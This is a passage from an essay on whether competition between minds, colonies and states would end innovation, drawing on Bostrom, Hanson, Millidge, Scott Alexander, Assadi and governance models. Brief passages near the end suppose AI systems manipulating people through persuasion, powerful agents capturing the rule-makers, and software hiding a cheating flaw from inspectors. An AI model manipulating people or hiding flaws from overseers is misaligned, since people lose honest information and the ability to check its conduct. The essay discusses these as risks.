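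Bostrom thinks today's wealth hides this danger because people have far fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every month while the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year, and income per upload would have fallen to about 1/3,900 of its original level. In practice, they would run out of resources long before that and have nothing to spare for hobbies. Bostrom considers whether some apparently useless behaviour might survive as display, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. He doubts it, since uploads may not need to attract mates and an auditor could check their qualities more efficiently.

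Neither scenario necessarily ends innovation. Bostrom sets aside futures in which complexity declines, and unconscious modules might keep producing new designs as long as these were profitable. The second scenario is closer to stagnation because its workers may only be improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values and that each colony makes its own decisions. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an unsettled star system, so it belongs to whoever gets there first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that can found further colonies. Given enough time, the front of the expansion will consist of descendants of the fastest colonists, whatever the first colonists wanted.

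Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey, on average. If x is the distance between one colony and the next and T is the time between their foundations, selection at the front favours the strategy with

the largest x/T for which N/A ≥ 1

Suppose the next suitable star is 10 light years away and the journey takes 20 years. Colonists who build for 20 years before launching advance at 10/40, or a quarter, of the speed of light. Those who launch after five years advance at 10/25, or two fifths, and they win the race if, on average, at least one of their seeds survives. Colonists who average two survivors could have left sooner with fewer seeds. Hanson concludes that each colony at the very front ends up with one surviving seed on average, however many it launches.

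He compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind would still have their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations.

But Hanson's model also assumes that technology no longer changes, which he considers plausible once people know the laws of physics and have explored a very wide range of designs. The model therefore describes what selection would do after technical innovation had ended, so it can't show that selection would end innovation. Hanson also says he neglected slower waves of settlers, who might have quite different values. A second wave travelling at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have reached less than half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), but it could use what the first wave had left there.

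The number of generations matters too. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with settlement over very long distances, which takes only a few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to change the settlers.

### Why plankton are not all the same

Millidge replied to fears of this kind in a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Plankton compete fiercely for light in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, its neighbours also come under more selection pressure to counter it, which helps rarer species with different strategies. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

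Millidge adds that competition produced many of the traits that Bostrom fears it will remove. Curiosity and play lead animals to explore, and groups whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. But he expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power and repeated dealings between the same agents. Agents clever enough to calculate when betrayal would benefit them might not need a general rule against it.

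The plankton show that severe competition need not make everything alike. They are weaker evidence about uploads, because a plankton cell cannot use its neighbour's best parts. If every agent could use the best module for each task, specialists might still flourish, but the agents that combined these modules could become very similar. The champions of separate Core War runs also came to behave more alike.

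### Three steps to an eye

Even when exploring would eventually bring a benefit, an explorer may not survive long enough to receive it. Scott Alexander's essay *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which have to evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part makes an animal need 1 per cent more food. Real eyes probably evolved differently, with some benefit at every stage.

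Slack, in the form of weaker pressure, could help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 animals have the first part, and their number shrinks by 1 per cent each generation because eyeless animals do slightly better. Over all generations, 1,000/0.01, or 100,000, such animals will live. If one in 500,000 is born with the second part, the chance that it ever appears is about 18 per cent. If food is plentiful, so that their number shrinks by only 0.1 per cent each generation, a million will live and the chance rises to about 86 per cent.

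One drawback of weak pressure is that it also slows the spread of a complete eye. For example, animals with a complete eye might leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others under strong pressure, but only 1 per cent more under weak pressure.

| Pressure | Chance that the second part appears | Generations for a complete eye to spread from 1 in 10,000 animals to half |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18% | 97 |
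| Weak | 86% | 926 |
| None | Near 100%, given enough time | It spreads only by luck |

Scott Alexander concludes that evolution works best somewhere between total competition and none. The best arrangement might alternate between the two, or keep populations mostly apart with occasional contact, like the pairs of students in Montpellier.

His example from industry is the Japanese car. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave companies such as Toyota time to develop new production methods while they were still worse than their American rivals. American tariffs were low enough for the improved Japanese cars to win customers in the United States later, and American companies then had to adopt similar methods to compete. One success doesn't show that tariffs usually work this way, since a protected company can also take the profits without improving anything.

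Competitors can rarely give themselves slack. Suppose a university reviews its researchers every year. Someone who begins a three-stage project will have little to show at the first review and may lose the job to a colleague with five papers on fashionable topics. The university can solve this by offering permanent posts, and if it competes with other universities for reputation, it has a reason to find out whether those posts improve research. Competition between groups can thus favour rules that limit competition inside them, much as the outer loop in PBT-NCA selected worlds whose internal rivalry stayed varied. A singleton could provide far more slack than any university, but it would have no rivals whose success could show that its rules were bad.

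Millidge doubts that slack does much good. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* argues that slack mostly produces random drift, and that most changes to a good design make it worse. Drift is a poor way to evolve eyes, but the eyeless animals have no better one, and slack gives them more attempts.

### One winner or one merged mind

Competition may also end because one country wins. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Assadi describes how the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar burst of growth could take a country that already had 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent. That country could then conquer the rest, unless several countries grew quickly at once or the others still had weapons that could deter it.

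In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), Millidge describes a more peaceful route. He starts with a world of many AI minds that can exchange thoughts much faster than people can exchange words. He compares human minds to countries that trade through a single port, with one ship leaving each day. AI minds, with the equivalent of thousands of ports, would each specialize in what they did relatively well and depend on others for the rest, rather like Bostrom's uploads.

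Better communication also makes large organizations easier to run. According to Coase's theory, a firm buys a service from outsiders when that costs less than organizing the work internally. Cheaper communication lowers both costs, and in practice firms and states have grown larger. Millidge thinks that minds with fast enough connections might likewise merge into "superminds", whose size would be limited only by the time light takes to cross them. Self-sufficiency would pass from the parts to the larger minds they formed.

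He also expects most thinking to come to consist of reusing stored answers. He pictures a civilization's knowledge as a sphere, with original work going on at the surface and people inside looking up what others have already found. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, so when the radius doubles, original work's share of all thinking halves. But the surface becomes four times as large, so original work could become relatively rare even as the total amount of it grew.

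Upkeep could be a more serious problem. Old files become unreadable and the meanings of words drift, so a civilization has to keep renewing what it knows. If that work grows with the volume of the sphere, it could eventually leave no effort for anything new. Millidge compares this to a standard model of economic growth, in which growth stops once replacing worn-out equipment uses up all investment, unless technology improves.

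Mergers between minds could produce important novelties, as the merger that gave cells their mitochondria did, but only until everything had merged. Distance might prevent a complete merger. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the sun, and Millidge expects remote settlers to solve many problems for themselves, including some that others have already solved. A civilization spread over many stars might therefore stay divided even if its members wanted to unite.

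### Can humanity choose its future?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over it. They did so even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Farming later made cities and writing possible, so a future that almost nobody would have chosen can still be very inventive.

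Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Strong agreements between independent powers could do the same. And if defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors without losing its territory to them. Assuming that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, and leaving aside extinction, its probability must be at least

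P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers, but someone who put the three probabilities at 60, 70 and 50 per cent would get a minimum of 21 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition within it.

Defence has protected some ways of life. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, for example, faced no farmers until ships could reach them. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman asked how large an advantage "Locusts", who care only about expanding, would have over "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. Assadi credits Shulman with the idea that groups with unusual values could compete hard at first and live by those values once they were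 safe. Selection would then remove only the impatient groups. The plan depends on secure borders and on the groups keeping their values until they can live by them.

Assadi also explains that modern societies can keep so many customs that seem to put them at a disadvantage because technology changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutions that suit any one stage of it. If technology stopped changing, selection could catch up. Continuing innovation may therefore protect variety, and competition may be most likely to make societies alike after innovation has slowed for some other reason. But competition could also change people's values while technology was still advancing. Even if they later gained control of their future, they might no longer care about discovery.

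Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of future settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era. Yet he has long worried that a world government might rot, as old software does, or forbid the settlement of space. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* adds that a world government could also be dangerous because it governed well. Such a government might use futarchy, Hanson's system of choosing policies with betting markets, to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might then be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while gradual cultural change reduced the population to extinction.

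If there were rivals, a society in decline would lose ground to others that had avoided the same mistake. Hanson thus defends competition as insurance against a bad central goal, and his argument doesn't require competition to produce a pleasant future. He even suggests that a big regional government, with a long-term goal that ruled out collapse, might be just what humanity needs to reach the stars.

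### Combining common rules with competition

Several thinkers have proposed rules that would prevent the worst kinds of competition and allow the rest. Bostrom would give the most power to a central authority. His singleton could tax the renting of mental modules, subsidize minds that enjoy their lives and ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent. It would not have to abolish efficient but joyless agents, many of which could be useful. Within these limits, it could maintain many different societies. He argues that one state acting alone could not keep up these policies for long, because rivals without such taxes would outgrow it. If the state grew by 2 per cent a year and a rival that started at the same size grew by 3 per cent, the rival's economy would be about 2.7 times as large after one century and about 130 times as large after five centuries.

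The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a lighter framework in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People could form any community they liked, including a strict religious or communist one, but nobody could force others to join, and everyone could leave. A central authority would protect communities from attack and enforce the right to leave. Nozick thought people were too different for one society to suit them all, and nobody could design the best societies in advance. He proposed letting people try many societies and abandon those in which too few wanted to stay.

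That gives every resident a say in which experiments continue, so the framework has many independent evaluators. But it offers little protection against Bostrom's copying uploads, which could obey every rule, attack nobody and still buy up most of the world's resources. The other communities might keep as many members as before while their share of resources shrank towards zero. Bostrom also counts this as a disaster, because of what those communities could have done with the resources.

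Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied systems with no single centre. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision, such as towns and water districts. These could compete, make contracts with one another and use shared institutions to settle disputes. Elinor Ostrom later showed that people who share a resource often manage it without either a state or private owners. Assadi retells one of her cases, from Alanya in Turkey, where fishers agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

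In such a system, one town can try a new method while its neighbours wait to see whether it works. Rules are easiest to enforce where cheating is visible. A fisher in the wrong place would soon meet the person whose turn it was to fish there, but people might not notice a secret laboratory or a ship leaving for another star.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation means working out what we want and learning from one another, while competition includes making money, fighting wars and trying to win elections. He worries that competitive pressure will decide what people come to believe and value. One remedy would be to pause competition until people had thought things through, but rivals might find it hard to agree on a pause. Christiano's alternative is to have AI systems compete for money and influence on people's behalf, protecting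 them and keeping their options open while they deliberate. If everyone's AI systems were about equally good, people who took a century to make up their minds would not fall behind people who decided at once.

Critics have argued that AI systems may become so persuasive that people can't tell honest argument from manipulation, and that small groups that trust each other might then stop listening to anyone else. They have also argued that competition may correct communities whose deliberation goes wrong. For example, a country might give up a bad economic doctrine only because its neighbours are visibly richer. If its income were guaranteed, it could keep the doctrine for ever.

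| Arrangement | What is fixed | What may vary | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's singleton | Its supremacy and constitution | Societies and kinds of mind that threaten neither | Its inhabitants or a central ruler, depending on the constitution |
| Nozick's framework | The right to leave and the ban on forcing others to join | The way of life in each community | Left largely open |
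| Polycentric governance | Shared ways of settling disputes | Local rules and services | Mainly the people who live under them |
| Christiano's proposal | The protection of deliberation from competition | People's values and conclusions | The powers that agree to protect it |

### Who controls the rule-keeper?

Bostrom argues that a singleton "need not prohibit novelty and experimentation", because it could step in later if a development proved dangerous. That works for an invention that spreads slowly and gives some warning. If a new kind of mind could copy itself across the world in a day, the singleton would have to judge it before the experiment began. It would face the same problem as Hayek's planning board, which had to assess an outsider's method before anyone had tried it, and it would also have its own position to protect.

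A rule-keeper that cared only about staying in power might prefer to stop all change. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and would find "Avoid all change" easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threatened it. The Ostroms' system offers some protection, because a town council that bans an invention can't ban it in the next town. Nozick's central authority would be more dangerous. He recognized that controlling it was a difficult and important problem, but said he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and the separation of powers.

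Competitors may also take over the body that enforces the rules. Bostrom warns that powerful agents without human values might persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. The tax he proposes would fall on the most productive agents, who would have the strongest reason to fight it and the most money to do so. Elections might not help if voters could copy themselves. If uploads made up 1 per cent of the electorate and doubled every month while the number of other voters stayed the same, they would have a majority after seven months. A democratic singleton would therefore need rules about copying, or about who could vote, before the first such group appeared.

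Even if nobody had captured the rule-keeper, its rules could have unintended results. Scott Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists divided insects into groups and killed off any group that grew too large, hoping to breed insects that had fewer young. The insects instead evolved to eat one another's young, which kept the groups small even though each insect still produced many offspring. Firms that face a limit on their combined output might similarly sabotage one another instead of producing less.

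Rivals could try to avoid a central rule-keeper by jointly building machines to enforce their agreements. Assadi mentions this idea but gives an example of how it could fail. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software that would appear to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but would secretly let one side cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object as a weapon even if it contained very little nuclear material. If one side can hide such a flaw in a short program, it may be able to hide one in a much larger enforcement system. Having several independent teams examine the system would help if they didn't all use the same method.

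Space makes enforcement harder still. To prevent Hanson's wildfire, a common authority would need to decide who could settle which stars and get its agents there no later than the settlers. It could put an identical enforcer on every ship before departure. But the enforcers would carry any mistake in the rules to every new colony, and a correction sent from home might never catch up with ships already travelling close to the speed of light.
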